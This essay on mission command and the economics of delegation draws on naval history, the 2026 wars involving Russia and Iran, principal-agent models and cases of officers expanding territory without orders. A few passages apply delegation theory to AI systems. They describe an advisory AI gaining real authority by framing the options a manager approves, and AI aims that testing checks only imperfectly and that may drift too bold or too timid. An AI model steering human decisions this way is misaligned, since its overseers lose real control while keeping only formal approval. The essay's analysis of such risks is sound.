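Some historians think good communications erode the habits that mission command depends on. Andrew Gordon argued this at length in *The Rules of the Game* (1996), a study of the Royal Navy before and during the Battle of Jutland. Over the nineteenth century, the navy developed flag signals so elaborate that an admiral could direct every turn of a fleet. The flags were easy to read in peacetime, so admirals used them for smaller and smaller matters. Officers who acted before a signal came risked a rebuke, so it was safer to wait.

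Vice-Admiral George Tryon tried to reduce reliance on signals by having his captains manoeuvre with very few of them. In 1893 he ordered two columns of ships to turn towards each other when they were too close to do so safely. The admiral leading the other column saw the danger and hesitated, but turned when Tryon signalled to ask what he was waiting for. His ship rammed and sank Tryon's, killing 358 men, including Tryon. Although the collision happened because the admiral obeyed a signal, Tryon's experiments with using fewer signals lost favour after his death.

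At Jutland, on 31 May 1916, Vice-Admiral David Beatty signalled by flag for his battlecruisers to turn towards the Germans, but the four battleships supporting him could not read the flags through the smoke. Their commander, Hugh Evan-Thomas, could see Beatty turning but held his course for several minutes, and the gap between them grew to about ten miles. That night, several British ships sighted German battleships escaping behind the main British fleet. The British captains neither opened fire nor told the commander-in-chief, John Jellicoe, and some assumed that he already knew.

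Jellicoe's defenders reply that about 150 British warships were moving fast in poor visibility, where ships acting independently could have rammed or shelled one another. His best decision of the day also depended on central command. Around 6:15 in the evening, with scanty and contradictory reports, he ordered 24 battleships into a single line across the Germans' path, which no captain could have arranged alone. Gordon's argument is stronger for the night, when captains who could see the enemy needed only to report it or shoot.

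The loss of convoy PQ 17 in July 1942 shows how orders from a distant headquarters can contribute to a disaster. The convoy was carrying supplies to the Soviet Union when Dudley Pound, head of the Royal Navy, feared that the German battleship *Tirpitz* was about to attack it. On the evening of 4 July he sent three signals from London within half an hour, ordering the cruisers to withdraw at high speed, the convoy to disperse and then the convoy to scatter. The officers at sea concluded that *Tirpitz* must be about to appear, and the convoy's destroyers left with the cruisers to fight her. *Tirpitz* was still in harbour in Norway. Aircraft and submarines hunted down the unprotected merchant ships, and 24 of the 35 that had set out were lost.

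Pound had a reason to intervene, because he could read decrypted German messages and the officers at sea could not. Commanders at the centre sometimes ought to decide when they know more than the person on the spot. But he sent his conclusion without the evidence behind it. If he had reported that *Tirpitz* might have sailed and that nobody was sure, the officers at sea could have weighed the threat against what they saw and kept the destroyers with the convoy until they knew more.

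Critics today say navies praise mission command but fail to practise it. Milan Vego of the US Naval War College argued in *Mission Command and Zero Error Tolerance Cannot Coexist* (2018) that a service that ends careers over small mistakes teaches its officers to ask permission.

The US Navy's defenders can point to *command by negation*, under which an officer, such as the one in charge of a task force's air defence, announces what he is about to do and does it unless the admiral objects. If the link fails, he carries on, as a machine with a human on the loop would. Submarine captains also decide a great deal for themselves, because they often have to stay silent to stay hidden.

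A government will want to make some decisions itself, though, whenever it has the means. In the Falklands War of 1982, the British admiral in the South Atlantic ordered the submarine *Conqueror* to attack the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*, although he had no authority over submarines. Fleet headquarters near London removed his order from the satellite, and ministers approved the attack that same day. They could do so only because the link was good enough. A navy that gets used to such a link has few occasions to practise without it.

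### Russian units without Starlink

In early February 2026 many Russian units in Ukraine abruptly lost access to Starlink. SpaceX, which owns Starlink, did not sell the service in Russia, but Russian troops had obtained terminals through third countries and used them to send drone video to headquarters and steer attack drones. According to The Insider's *No connection* (2026), a drone reportedly controlled through Starlink hit a passenger train in Ukraine's Kharkiv region on 27 January and killed six people. Ukraine and SpaceX then drew up a whitelist of registered terminals, and SpaceX disconnected the rest. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, published by the Warsaw think tank OSW, dates the cut-off to 5 February.

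After the Starlink shutdown, Russian soldiers still had radios, field telephones and cables, so they lost bandwidth and speed more than contact. Command posts in the rear could use wired connections, but infantry and drone crews near the front had far fewer alternatives, according to an analyst interviewed for *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (Kitachayev, 2026). Russian war bloggers complained that information now took hours, rather than minutes, to pass between units and command posts (Stuart, 2026, *Ukraine reclaims more than 200km of territory*). *Russian army faces comms crisis amid Starlink cut and Kremlin crackdown* (Spencer and Goedemans, 2026) says friendly fire reportedly killed 12 Russian soldiers on one part of the front after a terminal failed.

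The Russian army's centralized command probably made the loss of Starlink worse. *Russia's Cap on Partner Aid* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an army that treats delegation and initiative as threats, and cites a Russian regiment's staff as saying that there is in effect no command at company level. Decisions to fire go up to the battalion. Starlink had made this workable because a headquarters could watch small assault groups by drone and guide them from one position to the next. The Russian war correspondent Alexander Sladkov complained that support for "every assault trooper" had vanished along with the video conferences.

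The fall in assaults is weak evidence of the cut-off's effect. The Insider, using figures from Ukraine's General Staff, gives 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. But the average for January and February was around 180 a day, so 1 February was exceptional, and the count had already fallen by 2 February, three days before the cut-off date that OSW gives. The pace of Russian advances is somewhat better evidence, dropping from 141 square kilometres in the last week of January to 74 in the week of 8 to 14 February, according to figures from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, in NV's *Ukraine pushes Russian forces back, no defense collapse on front predicted* (2026).

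The news agency AFP calculated from ISW's data that Ukrainian forces then retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, the most in so short a time since their counter-offensive of June 2023. Kyiv and military analysts agreed that Russia had controlled 72 square kilometres of this land, while the other 129 were areas that Moscow claimed (BSS, *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week*, 2026). The Insider mentions a more conservative estimate of 49 square kilometres for the main sectors of the attack.

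Some of the land may have changed hands earlier than reported. A Ukrainian soldier in Gwara Media's *AFP says Ukraine made fastest gains since 2023 last week* (2026) laughed at the news and said his side had held some of the villages for two months. ISW's method could produce such a lag. Ukrinform's *Ukraine regains more ground than it loses in February* (2026) explains that ISW keeps an area marked as Russian until it has enough public evidence that the Russians have left.

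On 10 February Russia's own internet censor also began to slow Telegram, the messaging app many units used to send coordinates and coordinate air defence (Kolomychenko, *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, 2026). Ukraine had moved troops from the Pokrovsk area to the sector where it attacked. Russian gains had already been shrinking for months, from a peak of about 600 square kilometres in November 2025 (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *ISW*, 2026). *Sitrep for Feb. 13-16, 2026* (2026), from the independent investigators at Conflict Intelligence Team, found no significant loss of Russian command and control, though reactions may have slowed.

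Slower reactions could still matter a lot to an army under attack. Ukrainian troops also had a chance to prepare for the cut-off, because Ukraine's defence ministry had helped arrange it. ISW called the counterattacks an opportunistic response to favourable conditions, and a senior NATO official credited the cut-off with at least some of the gains, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026). That seems about right, but nobody has separated the effect of the Starlink cut-off from that of the fresh Ukrainian troops, and the data may not allow it.

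Russian units improvised quickly. OSW reports that by 9 February they were receiving large numbers of terminals for Russia's own Yamal and Express satellites and were linking drones through mesh networks, in which each radio passes on the others' signals. Soldiers disliked the Yamal dishes, which are large, easy to spot and easily knocked out of alignment by wind. Setting one up also required a code available only over the internet. Other units ran cables or chains of Wi-Fi antennas towards the front, and Ukrainian drone crews attacked the antennas.

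Some Russians paid Ukrainians to register terminals for them. A Ukrainian hacker group exploited this by running fake registration services on Telegram. According to The Insider, the group collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals and almost $6,000 in fees. In mid-2026 Yamal still had only four working satellites, while Starlink had 10,803, and CSIS judged that Russia had not replaced what it lost.

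### Iran's provincial commands

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps had spent two decades preparing to lose both its leaders and its communications. It had watched Iraq's centralised forces collapse in 2003 and wanted to avoid the same fate. In 2005 General Mohammad Jafari introduced a "mosaic defence", which led to a structure of 31 separate commands, according to The Soufan Center's *Iran’s ‘Mosaic Defense’ Strategy* (2026). Each has its own intelligence, weapons and command system. Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist in Washington, explained in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* that provincial commanders can make their own decisions if they are cut off from Tehran.

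The system was tested on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the Guards' commander, Mohammad Pakpour. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026), the Guards had delegated authority far down the ranks before the attack, and each commander had named successors across three ranks. Iranian forces began firing at Israel and the Gulf states almost at once and continued for weeks.

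On 1 March Iranian drones struck the port of Duqm in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. One hit a building housing foreign workers and injured one of them, according to The Jerusalem Post. That day Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that military units had become "independent and somewhat isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance. Iran International's *Iran military units acting independently, Foreign Minister says* (2026) quotes him as saying that what happened in Oman "was not our choice".

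On 7 March, President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to Iran's neighbours and said that the armed forces had been operating under a kind of "fire at will" authority, according to Tag (2026), in *Iranian President Apologizes to Neighbors and Rejects U.S. Surrender Demand*. He added that an interim leadership council had now told them not to attack neighbouring countries unless attacks came from those countries.

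Such statements let Tehran apologise for strikes without taking responsibility for them. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) argues that the claim of isolation was mostly rhetoric. Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the United Arab Emirates on the first day and attacked Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours, which disorganised units acting on their own would hardly have managed.

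The size of the salvo is good evidence of a plan, but units that already had target lists could have fired together that morning whether or not Tehran could reach them. Araghchi himself gave better evidence that they were not cut off. He said in the same interview that Tehran had told its forces to be careful about their targets, so he evidently thought such a message could reach them. ISW's *The Militant Republic of Iran* also concludes that Ahmad Vahidi, who succeeded Pakpour, oversaw the missile and drone attacks across the region.

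Most likely, Tehran had planned to attack the Gulf states and left at least some of the targets to local commanders. The attack on Duqm may then have been a real mistake, while the claim of isolation may have been a convenient excuse for the campaign as a whole. If so, either the general instructions did not rule out attacking Oman, or they did and a unit ignored them.

Comparing Iran's performance in 2025 and 2026 tests delegation better than comparing Iran with Russia. In June 2025 Israeli strikes killed many Iranian commanders, and Iran's salvos became less coordinated as the war went on. Carvalho and Rego (2026), in *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command*, argue that Iran held out better in 2026 because it had put mosaic defence fully into effect. They also note that the 2025 attack surprised Iran, whereas in 2026 it could see American forces gathering and had time to prepare. Delegation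 therefore cannot explain all of the improvement.

A missile crew with its own launchers and a list of fixed targets needs little information from anyone else, but a Russian assault group needs to know where its neighbours and the enemy's drones are at that moment. Russian company commanders with more authority might have coped better without Starlink, but they still could not have seen the drone video. Authority to fire did not protect Iran's launchers either. Iran's barrages shrank from hundreds of missiles in the first 48 hours to a few dozen launches a day within about a week, as American and Israeli aircraft destroyed the launchers.

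### Calling the units back

Tehran had given its units permission to fire and then had to get them to stop. The president's announcement of 7 March did not stop the strikes on the Gulf. One possible reason is that a communications link failed. Another is that the Guards answer only to the supreme leader, as Michigan Public's *Iran's president defies U.S. demands while apologizing for strikes on neighbors* (2026) points out, and the supreme leader was dead. A unit could have heard the president's announcement and still not considered itself bound by it.

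The ceasefire of 7 to 8 April went better. An American official expected orders to take some time to reach Guards units in the field, according to Newsquawk's *US official says ceasefire will begin this evening* (2026), and Iran gave a similar warning. Iran International's *Iran’s supreme leader orders all military units to cease fire* (2026) reported that about two hours after President Donald Trump announced the deal, state television read out an order from the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, for all military units to cease fire. A broadcast can reach a unit that has lost every military channel but still has a television or radio, and this one was in the name of the man the Guards were bound to obey.

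Even so, Iran fired 155 missiles and drones on 8 April after the ceasefire took effect, and 14 drones the next day, according to JINSA's *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (2026). On 9 April the truce appeared to be largely holding, in the words of Bloomberg Government's *Can the US, Iran Agree to a Durable End to the War?* (2026)

If the order was spreading slowly outwards, one would expect the firing to continue for a day and then die away. But some of the fire was probably deliberate. JINSA, an American think tank, suspects a mixture of damaged command and coercive signalling. ACLED's *Middle East Overview* (2026) describes the attacks on Gulf states that morning as a response to the bombing of an Iranian oil refinery on Lavan island. Crews firing in response to that morning's news are unlikely to have been out of contact.

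Slow communication became a less convincing excuse as the days passed. On 17 April Araghchi declared the Strait of Hormuz completely open to commercial ships. The next day the Guards' navy attacked several commercial ships and announced that no vessel of any nationality could pass, according to ISW's *Iran Update Special Report, April 18, 2026* (2026).

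## How much authority to hand over

Iran's Guards had wide authority to fire and were then hard to stop, while Russian company commanders had almost none and struggled when they lost their video. How much authority a centre should hand over depends mainly on how fast the situation changes and how far the local commander's aims differ from the centre's. Economists have studied this trade-off in firms since about 1980, and the core of their model needs only a little algebra.

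### The break-even delay

A patrol ship guards a harbour against minelayers. At any moment there is one best distance from the harbour for the ship, and headquarters' loss equals the square of the error. An error of 20 kilometres is therefore four times as bad as one of 10.

The best distance drifts at random as the minelayers change their routes. Because random steps partly cancel out, the average *squared* drift grows in proportion to time. If it grows by *s*² every hour, and headquarters sends the ship to the position that was best *t* hours ago, the average loss is *s*²*t*.

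The captain can see where the minelayers are now, but she is keen to fight them and would station herself a distance *b* further out than headquarters wants. This is the preference gap, the difference between what the local decision-maker wants and what the centre wants. If she decides, headquarters loses *b*², however old its own news is. The two losses are equal when *s*²*t* = *b*², so the break-even delay is

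*t* = *b*² / *s*²

With a gap of 20 kilometres and a squared drift of 50 square kilometres an hour, the break-even delay is 400 / 50, or eight hours. In that time the best position typically moves 20 kilometres, which is as far as the captain would stray by choice. If headquarters has news only two hours old, it should decide, because it loses 100 by deciding and 400 by leaving the decision to her. Halving the gap to 10 kilometres cuts the break-even delay to two hours. A navy whose captains largely share its aims can therefore hand over decisions at much shorter delays.

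On a slow link, *t* is the delay around the command loop and stays roughly constant. In a complete blackout, *t* grows by an hour every hour, and the best plan is for the captain to follow her last order at first and then switch to her own judgement. Suppose the blackout lasts 24 hours. The average loss is 600 if she keeps to her last order throughout, and 400 if she is free from the start. If she is ordered to hold her position for eight hours and then use her own judgement, the average loss is 333.

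Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu (2017), in *Remote Estimation of the Wiener Process over a Channel with Random Delay*, studied how to track such a randomly drifting quantity from delayed reports. If the timing of the reports does not depend on the drift, the best approach is to keep the latest report as recent as possible. They proved that it is better to report whenever the quantity has moved more than a certain amount since the last report. A captain who followed this rule would call only when the best position had shifted that far. Her silence would mean that little had changed, but headquarters could not distinguish it from silence caused by a jammed radio.

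Local decision-makers also make honest mistakes. If their errors are as likely to fall short as to overshoot, with an average square of *e*², the loss from handing over becomes *b*² + *e*² and the break-even delay becomes (*b*² + *e*²) / *s*². Suppose an uncrewed boat has a preference gap of only 5 kilometres, because its programmers matched its goals closely to those of headquarters, but it typically misjudges the best position by 25 kilometres. Its break-even delay is (25 + 625) / 50, or 13 hours. Better sensors that cut its typical error to 15 kilometres would reduce the delay to five hours. A captain with a 20-kilometre gap and a typical error of 10 kilometres has a break-even delay of ten hours, so headquarters should hand authority to the improved boat first.

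### Free choice up to a limit

Now suppose that headquarters has no current information and knows only that the best distance is between 0 and 100 kilometres, with every distance equally likely. In units of 100 kilometres, the best distance is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the captain's gap *b* is 0.2.

The best fixed order is to go to the midpoint, 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. Free choice gives an average loss of 0.2², or 0.040. Headquarters can do better than either by letting the captain choose freely up to a cap, *c*.

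If the best distance, *x*, is less than *c* − *b*, the captain can go where she likes, and the loss is *b*². If it is greater, she stops at the cap, and the loss is (*c* − *x*)². Averaged over all values of *x*, the loss is

*L* = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³] / 3

As *c* rises, *L* changes at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)². This is zero when 1 − *c* = *b*, so the best cap is *c* = 1 − *b*. For a gap of 0.2, the cap is 0.8, and the loss is 0.024 + 0.0053, or about 0.029.

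The cap restricts the captain only when the best distance is between 0.6 and 1. If she wants to go past the cap, that is evidence that the minelayers are far out, and headquarters' best estimate of the best distance is then 0.8.

The cap on a captain's choices should be lower when the gap is wider. At a gap of 0.4, headquarters loses 0.160 if the captain chooses freely, almost twice as much as under a fixed order, but only 0.075 if the captain chooses freely up to a cap of 0.6. At a gap of 0.5, the best cap is the same as the best fixed order, so headquarters gains nothing from the captain's knowledge.

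The limit should also loosen as a blackout goes on. Take the drifting minelayers again, and suppose the drift follows a bell curve. After eight hours, a fixed order and free choice each lose 400 square kilometres. Letting the captain choose any position up to about 10 kilometres beyond the last known best one reduces the loss to about 258. The best limit grows to about 28 kilometres after 16 hours and 46 after 24. Headquarters can write these distances into the orders beforehand, so that the captain gains freedom gradually.

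In *On The Theory of Delegation*, Bengt Holmström described a superior who cannot pay a subordinate for deciding well but can choose which decisions to permit. The subordinate then picks her favourite of these, an arrangement economists call bounded discretion. The best list of permitted decisions might leave out some in the middle, but Alonso and Matouschek showed in *Optimal delegation* (2008) that an unbroken range is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. According to *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), economists have also shown that when the gap in preferences is constant, like the captain's, no more elaborate scheme does better under fairly mild conditions, even one that uses lotteries.

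### Asking for reports instead

If the link still works, headquarters could ask the captain what she sees and then decide for itself. But she knows how it will use her answer. If headquarters believed her exact figures, she would add 20 kilometres to each to get the station she wants, and headquarters would soon learn to subtract 20.

The standard model of such talk is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's (1982), in which an informed sender sends messages that nobody can check. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) use the same set-up as the patrol example, with a uniformly distributed situation and squared losses. With a gap of 0.2, the captain can credibly report only whether the best distance is under or over 10 kilometres. Headquarters then orders her to the middle of the range she reports, which is 5 kilometres or 55. When the best distance is exactly 10 kilometres, she would like to be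 at 30, which is equally far from both, so neither message serves her better. The average loss is 0.061, which is worse than if headquarters let her choose.

| Rule | Loss with a gap of 0.2 | Loss with a gap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Captain reports, headquarters decides | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Free choice | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Free choice up to the best cap | 0.029 | 0.075 |

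With a gap of 0.4, her reports carry no information, so headquarters loses nothing by ignoring them and giving a fixed order. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a superior should hand over the decision, rather than ask for reports, unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the superior's own uncertainty. Handing over the decision can therefore be the better choice even when the communication link is perfect.

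Navies can make captains' reports more honest by comparing them with aerial photographs, or by reading the captains' logs afterwards and court-martialing any who lied. Where such checks work, unreliable reporting is a weaker reason to delegate authority.

### Formal and real authority

The right to decide is of little use to someone who lacks the information to exercise it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate finds out, she approves his proposal because she would probably do worse by choosing blindly, so he has real authority without formal authority.

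Giving the subordinate formal authority as well makes him work harder to find things out, because nobody can overrule him. Suppose the superior has an even chance of being informed, and her favourite project is worth half as much to the subordinate as his own. If she has formal authority, his knowledge matters only when she is uninformed, so learning the facts is worth half the value of his favourite project to him. If he has formal authority, he gets the full value when he is informed and can expect a quarter of it from her suggestions when he isn't. Learning the facts is then worth three quarters of that value, 50% more than when she has authority.

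In a complete blackout, the superior cannot be informed, so giving an officer formal authority makes no difference to her effort. Formal authority should increase effort most when contact is intermittent, because a captain who expects headquarters to regain contact and overrule her has less reason to send out scouts.

Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", an arrangement between full control and full delegation in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can stop him only at a large loss, so she intervenes only when a lot is at stake. The US Navy's command by negation is similar, though an admiral who objects early enough may lose little by doing so. Dessein, however, finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A subordinate who has to get a proposal past a veto has reason to tailor it,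 so it reveals less of what he knows.

Urgency also shifts real authority to subordinates. Aghion and Tirole show that the less time a decision allows, the less a superior investigates before approving what the subordinate proposes. This applies to an operator who has seconds to approve a strike from one blurred image. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same theory to AI systems that advise managers. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if a manager still approves every decision.

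### Units that must act together

The discussion so far has covered only one ship. If two ships guard neighbouring stretches of water, each has to adapt to its own conditions and also coordinate with the other. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, found that even this often does not require central control.

They model a firm with two divisions. Each division's loss is the squared distance between its decision and its local conditions, plus *δ* times the squared distance between the two decisions, so coordination matters more when *δ* is high. Each manager knows only his own division's local conditions. He puts a weight *λ* on his own division's results and 1 − *λ* on the other's. At *λ* = 1/2 he cares equally about both, and at *λ* = 1 only about his own. Either both managers report to headquarters, which makes both decisions, or they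 exchange messages and each makes his own division's decision.

If *λ* is above 1/2 but below 17/28 (about 0.61), leaving the decisions to the managers is better no matter how important coordination is, because of how managers exaggerate. When coordination matters more, headquarters favours a compromise more strongly and gives less weight to each manager's conditions, so both exaggerate more to influence the decision. When the managers talk to each other instead, a greater need for coordination makes each more willing to adjust to what the other says, so both exaggerate less.

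According to the paper's formulas, headquarters always gets better information about each division's conditions than the managers get from each other, but its lead shrinks as coordination becomes more important. At *λ* = 0.6 and *δ* = 1, reports to headquarters leave 3.6% of the original uncertainty about those conditions, and messages between the managers leave 6.4%. With *δ* at 10, the figures are 5.0% and 5.4%.

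The choice matters little when the managers' interests are close. At *λ* = 0.6 and *δ* = 1, the two arrangements differ in average loss by less than half a percent. Central control has a clearer advantage when coordination matters and the managers are selfish. At *λ* = 1 and *δ* = 1, leaving the decisions to them raises the average loss by about 9%.

For a force in a blackout, the important assumption is that the managers can talk to each other. The model fits quite well when two ships lose their satellite link but can still signal each other by lamp. It does not address the different and harder problem they face if they cannot exchange messages at all.

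### Which assumptions fail in war

The patrol model assumes that headquarters knows how far the captain's preferences differ from its own. Many kings badly misjudged this gap in their governors. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that assuming a known bias is unrealistic for AI systems, because their makers can test their aims only imperfectly. He et al. show that a superior who knows only the largest possible gap, and wants the best worst-case guarantee, should set the limits as if the gap were that large. But they assume that the superior knows which way the subordinate leans. An AI system that might be either too bold or too timid would need limits on both sides.

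Headquarters may also have no idea how likely each situation is. He and colleagues prove that, without lotteries, no rule can guarantee a loss below *b*² or 1/4, whichever is smaller. For a gap *b* of 0.2, this limit is 0.04. The cap of 0.8 meets it by keeping the loss at or below 0.04 across the whole range, so the cap improves the average without making the worst case worse than under free choice.

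Setting the limits at random can improve the guarantee. The best scheme found by He and colleagues always permits one default action, always forbids the actions just above it, and sometimes permits a range of higher actions whose limits vary at random. This cuts the worst average loss in any situation from 0.25 to about 0.17 when the gap is 0.5, but only from 0.040 to 0.039 when the gap is 0.2.

The model also assumes that the captain can see everything that matters, but only headquarters can follow changes in the truce talks. Suppose the facts that only headquarters can follow drift by *r*² an hour. On a slow link, headquarters can put its current knowledge of the talks into each order, and the break-even delay rises to *b*² / (*s*² − *r*²). With *r*² at 30, the delay rises from eight hours to 20. If *r*² is as large as *s*², headquarters should never hand over authority. In a complete blackout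 this correction disappears, because the last order is as out of date about the truce as the captain is.

Squared loss is a better measure of errors of a few kilometres than of the sinking of a neutral ship. If the captain has a 1 in 500 chance of making a mistake with a loss of 100,000 on the same scale, her average loss rises by 200, and the break-even delay rises from eight hours to 12. Such small probabilities are very hard to estimate from peacetime exercises. With machines, there is also the danger that a hundred boats running the same program may all make the same mistake on the same night. Forbidding the disastrous action outright is usually safer than delaying every kind of freedom to act because of it.

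The most seriously wrong assumption is that the situation drifts at random. An enemy who can jam the link will probably do so just before he moves, so the situation changes fastest when headquarters knows least. If the squared drift grows four times as fast under jamming, the captain's break-even delay falls from eight hours to two, and a navy that relies on the eight-hour figure from quiet months will hand over authority much too late. But an enemy who knows the rule can also exploit it by jamming until an aggressive captain gains authority to act, then luring her away from the harbour.

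A fixed cap also makes her predictable. With a cap of 80 kilometres, she will be at exactly 80 kilometres on two out of five patrols, and a submarine can wait for her there. Headquarters can make her less predictable by drawing a new cap at random between 75 and 85 kilometres before each patrol, which adds less than 2% to its average loss.

Some of these corrections make the handover time earlier and others make it later, so a single time for all of a captain's decisions makes little sense. Headquarters might let her move her patrol line after two hours of silence, because that situation changes fast and she can undo a mistake. It might forbid her to fire first on a neighbour's patrol boats however long the silence lasts.

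## Commanders and governors beyond the reach of their capital

A captain who opens fire on a neighbour's patrol boats can start a war that her government has forbidden. Before the telegraph, governments ran this risk on every distant frontier. Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal (here the government) gives a task to an agent who knows more about local conditions and may want something different. Distance tends to increase these differences in knowledge and aims. A governor on the frontier sees the danger next door every day, while ministers at home also have to think about taxes, allies and the next election.

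### Conquests that nobody at home had ordered

The political scientist Nicholas Anderson counted how often such agents enlarged their country without permission. In *Inadvertent Expansion* he collected 258 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which a great power took foreign territory by force or pressure and meant to keep it. He called a case intentional if the head of government or a senior minister had approved it in advance, and inadvertent if one primary source or two secondary sources showed that people on the spot had acted without approval. Histories often report only that "Russia" or "Japan" took a province, which makes it hard to establish who made the decision.

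Of the 251 cases Anderson could classify, 55 (22%) were inadvertent, including 20 by Britain and 19 by France. The inadvertent cases include Singapore, which Stamford Raffles acquired in 1819 without asking London, and Manchuria, which Japanese officers overran in 1931 and 1932. Anderson suspects that he has missed some, because leaders have reason to hide episodes that make them look incompetent.

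Unauthorised expansion was much rarer where the territory already had a telegraph station:

| | Telegraph station | No telegraph station |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in advance | 121 | 75 |
| Not approved | 10 | 45 |
| Share not approved | 8% | 38% |

The telegraph spread late in the period and reached nearby places first, which could have produced the same pattern. When Anderson held the year, distance from the capital and several other factors constant, a telegraph station still made an expansion 23 percentage points less likely to be unauthorised.

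Risky expansions were also less likely to be unauthorised. Anderson counted an expansion as risky if, for example, the land belonged to another great power or its ally, or bordered another great power. Of the risky expansions, 9% were unauthorised, against 32% of the others, and the difference was still 14 percentage points after the same adjustments. This result is less secure because it loses statistical significance once he controls for sub-Saharan Africa, where many of the unauthorised cases took place.

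The data's biggest weakness is that they include only successful expansions. When an officer raised a flag and his government quietly told him to take it down, the episode usually left little trace in the archives. The 22% is therefore a share of the conquests that governments kept, and nobody knows how many more they refused.

The gap also makes the telegraph result harder to interpret. A telegraph may have deterred officers from acting alone, or let ministers disown them before the conquest was complete. It may also have let an ambitious officer get approval first, in which case the same conquest would count as intentional. Anderson's detailed study of five failed cases helps to explain why governments refuse, but the missing rate cannot be calculated from those five cases.

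### Jackson in Florida

In late 1817 the United States was at war with the Seminoles, Native Americans living in Spanish Florida, many of whom US forces had driven off their land further north. On 16 December the secretary of war, John Calhoun, told the general in command, Edmund Gaines, that he could pursue them across the border, but that he must stop and inform Washington if they took shelter in a Spanish fort. Ten days later Calhoun gave the command to Andrew Jackson, the victor of the Battle of New Orleans. He ordered Jackson to end the conflict but did not repeat the restriction on Spanish forts.

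Jackson had read Gaines's orders and disliked them. Anderson's account describes a letter Jackson wrote to President James Monroe on 6 January 1818, before he knew of his own appointment. He offered to seize East Florida within sixty days if someone told him privately that the government wanted it. Monroe was ill, and the letter lay unanswered among his papers for a year. On 30 January Monroe asked Calhoun to tell Jackson not to attack any Spanish post, but apparently nobody sent the order. Jackson claimed years later that Monroe had approved his plan through a congressman, John Rhea, but most historians do not believe him.

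Jackson crossed the border in mid-March, burned Seminole villages and took the Spanish fort of St. Marks on 7 April. He also executed two British subjects whom he accused of helping the Seminoles. On 24 May he captured Pensacola, the capital of West Florida. He then appointed an American governor, arranged to collect taxes and shipped the Spanish governor to Cuba. The campaign took eighty days, and he lost seven men.

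Letters between Washington and Florida took about a month each way. Jackson's report on St. Marks reached the government on 4 May. If Calhoun had ordered him to stop that day, the order would have arrived more than a week after Pensacola fell. But the cabinet was content to wait for more news.

Monroe's cabinet met six times between 15 and 21 July to decide what to do, and most members at first opposed Jackson. Calhoun expected a war with Spain, which Britain might join. But the secretary of state, John Quincy Adams, was negotiating with Spain for Florida, and he saw that Jackson had already done the work of taking it and had shown that Spain could not defend it. Jackson was also the most popular soldier in the country. Adams warned that if the government disowned Jackson, the general would resign and turn much of the public against it.

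Monroe compromised. His government announced that Jackson had acted on his own responsibility but from patriotic motives. It would give back Pensacola, because only Congress could declare war and keeping the town would have amounted to declaring one. It would hold St. Marks until Spain sent a proper garrison, and keep a third fort indefinitely. The danger of a wider war soon faded because Spain was busy with rebellions across Latin America and the British foreign secretary declined to make an issue of the executions. In February 1819 Spain signed a treaty ceding Florida, and Jackson later became its first American governor.

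By 1836 Jackson was president, and American settlers under his friend Sam Houston had won Texas from Mexico. The settlers voted 3,277 to 91 to join the United States. Jackson had tried for years to buy Texas, but he refused this offer because he expected it to mean war with Mexico. Anderson concludes that the preference gap between capital and frontier comes largely from the positions people hold. If so, choosing frontier commanders for their loyalty will close only part of the gap.

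### How the Royal Navy managed captains it could not watch

A government can also reward, punish or monitor its agents, and Britain's Royal Navy did all three in the age of sail. The economist Douglas Allen explained its methods in *The British Navy Rules* (2002). The Admiralty, which ran the navy from London, could rarely tell a lazy or timid captain from an unlucky one, because any captain who missed a battle could blame the wind.

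Captains earned most of their fortunes from *prize money*, a share of the value of the ships they captured. This gave them a strong reason to seek out enemy ships, though not necessarily warships. In 1762 two British ships took the *Hermione*, a lightly defended Spanish treasure ship, and each captain received about £65,000, enough to live in luxury for life. A French warship of similar size would have been worth far less, and a captain might have died fighting it. The navy needed other rules to make captains fight when it was not profitable.

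In the line of battle, the ships of a fleet sailed in single file at fixed distances, so a captain who hung back left a gap that his admiral and everyone else could see. British admirals also preferred to attack from upwind. Allen points out that a frightened captain could not then flee downwind, because the enemy was there.

The lieutenants and the sailing master kept their own logs, which the Admiralty could compare with the captain's. The Admiralty, rather than the captain, commissioned the lieutenants, and a victory could win them promotion, so they had little reason to cover up for a captain who avoided battle. The navy also had more captains than ships, and those without a ship lived on half pay with no chance of prize money. If the Admiralty suspected a captain of shirking, it could leave him ashore without proving anything. An influential patron could get him another ship, but patrons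 would want to back men who fought, to avoid embarrassment.

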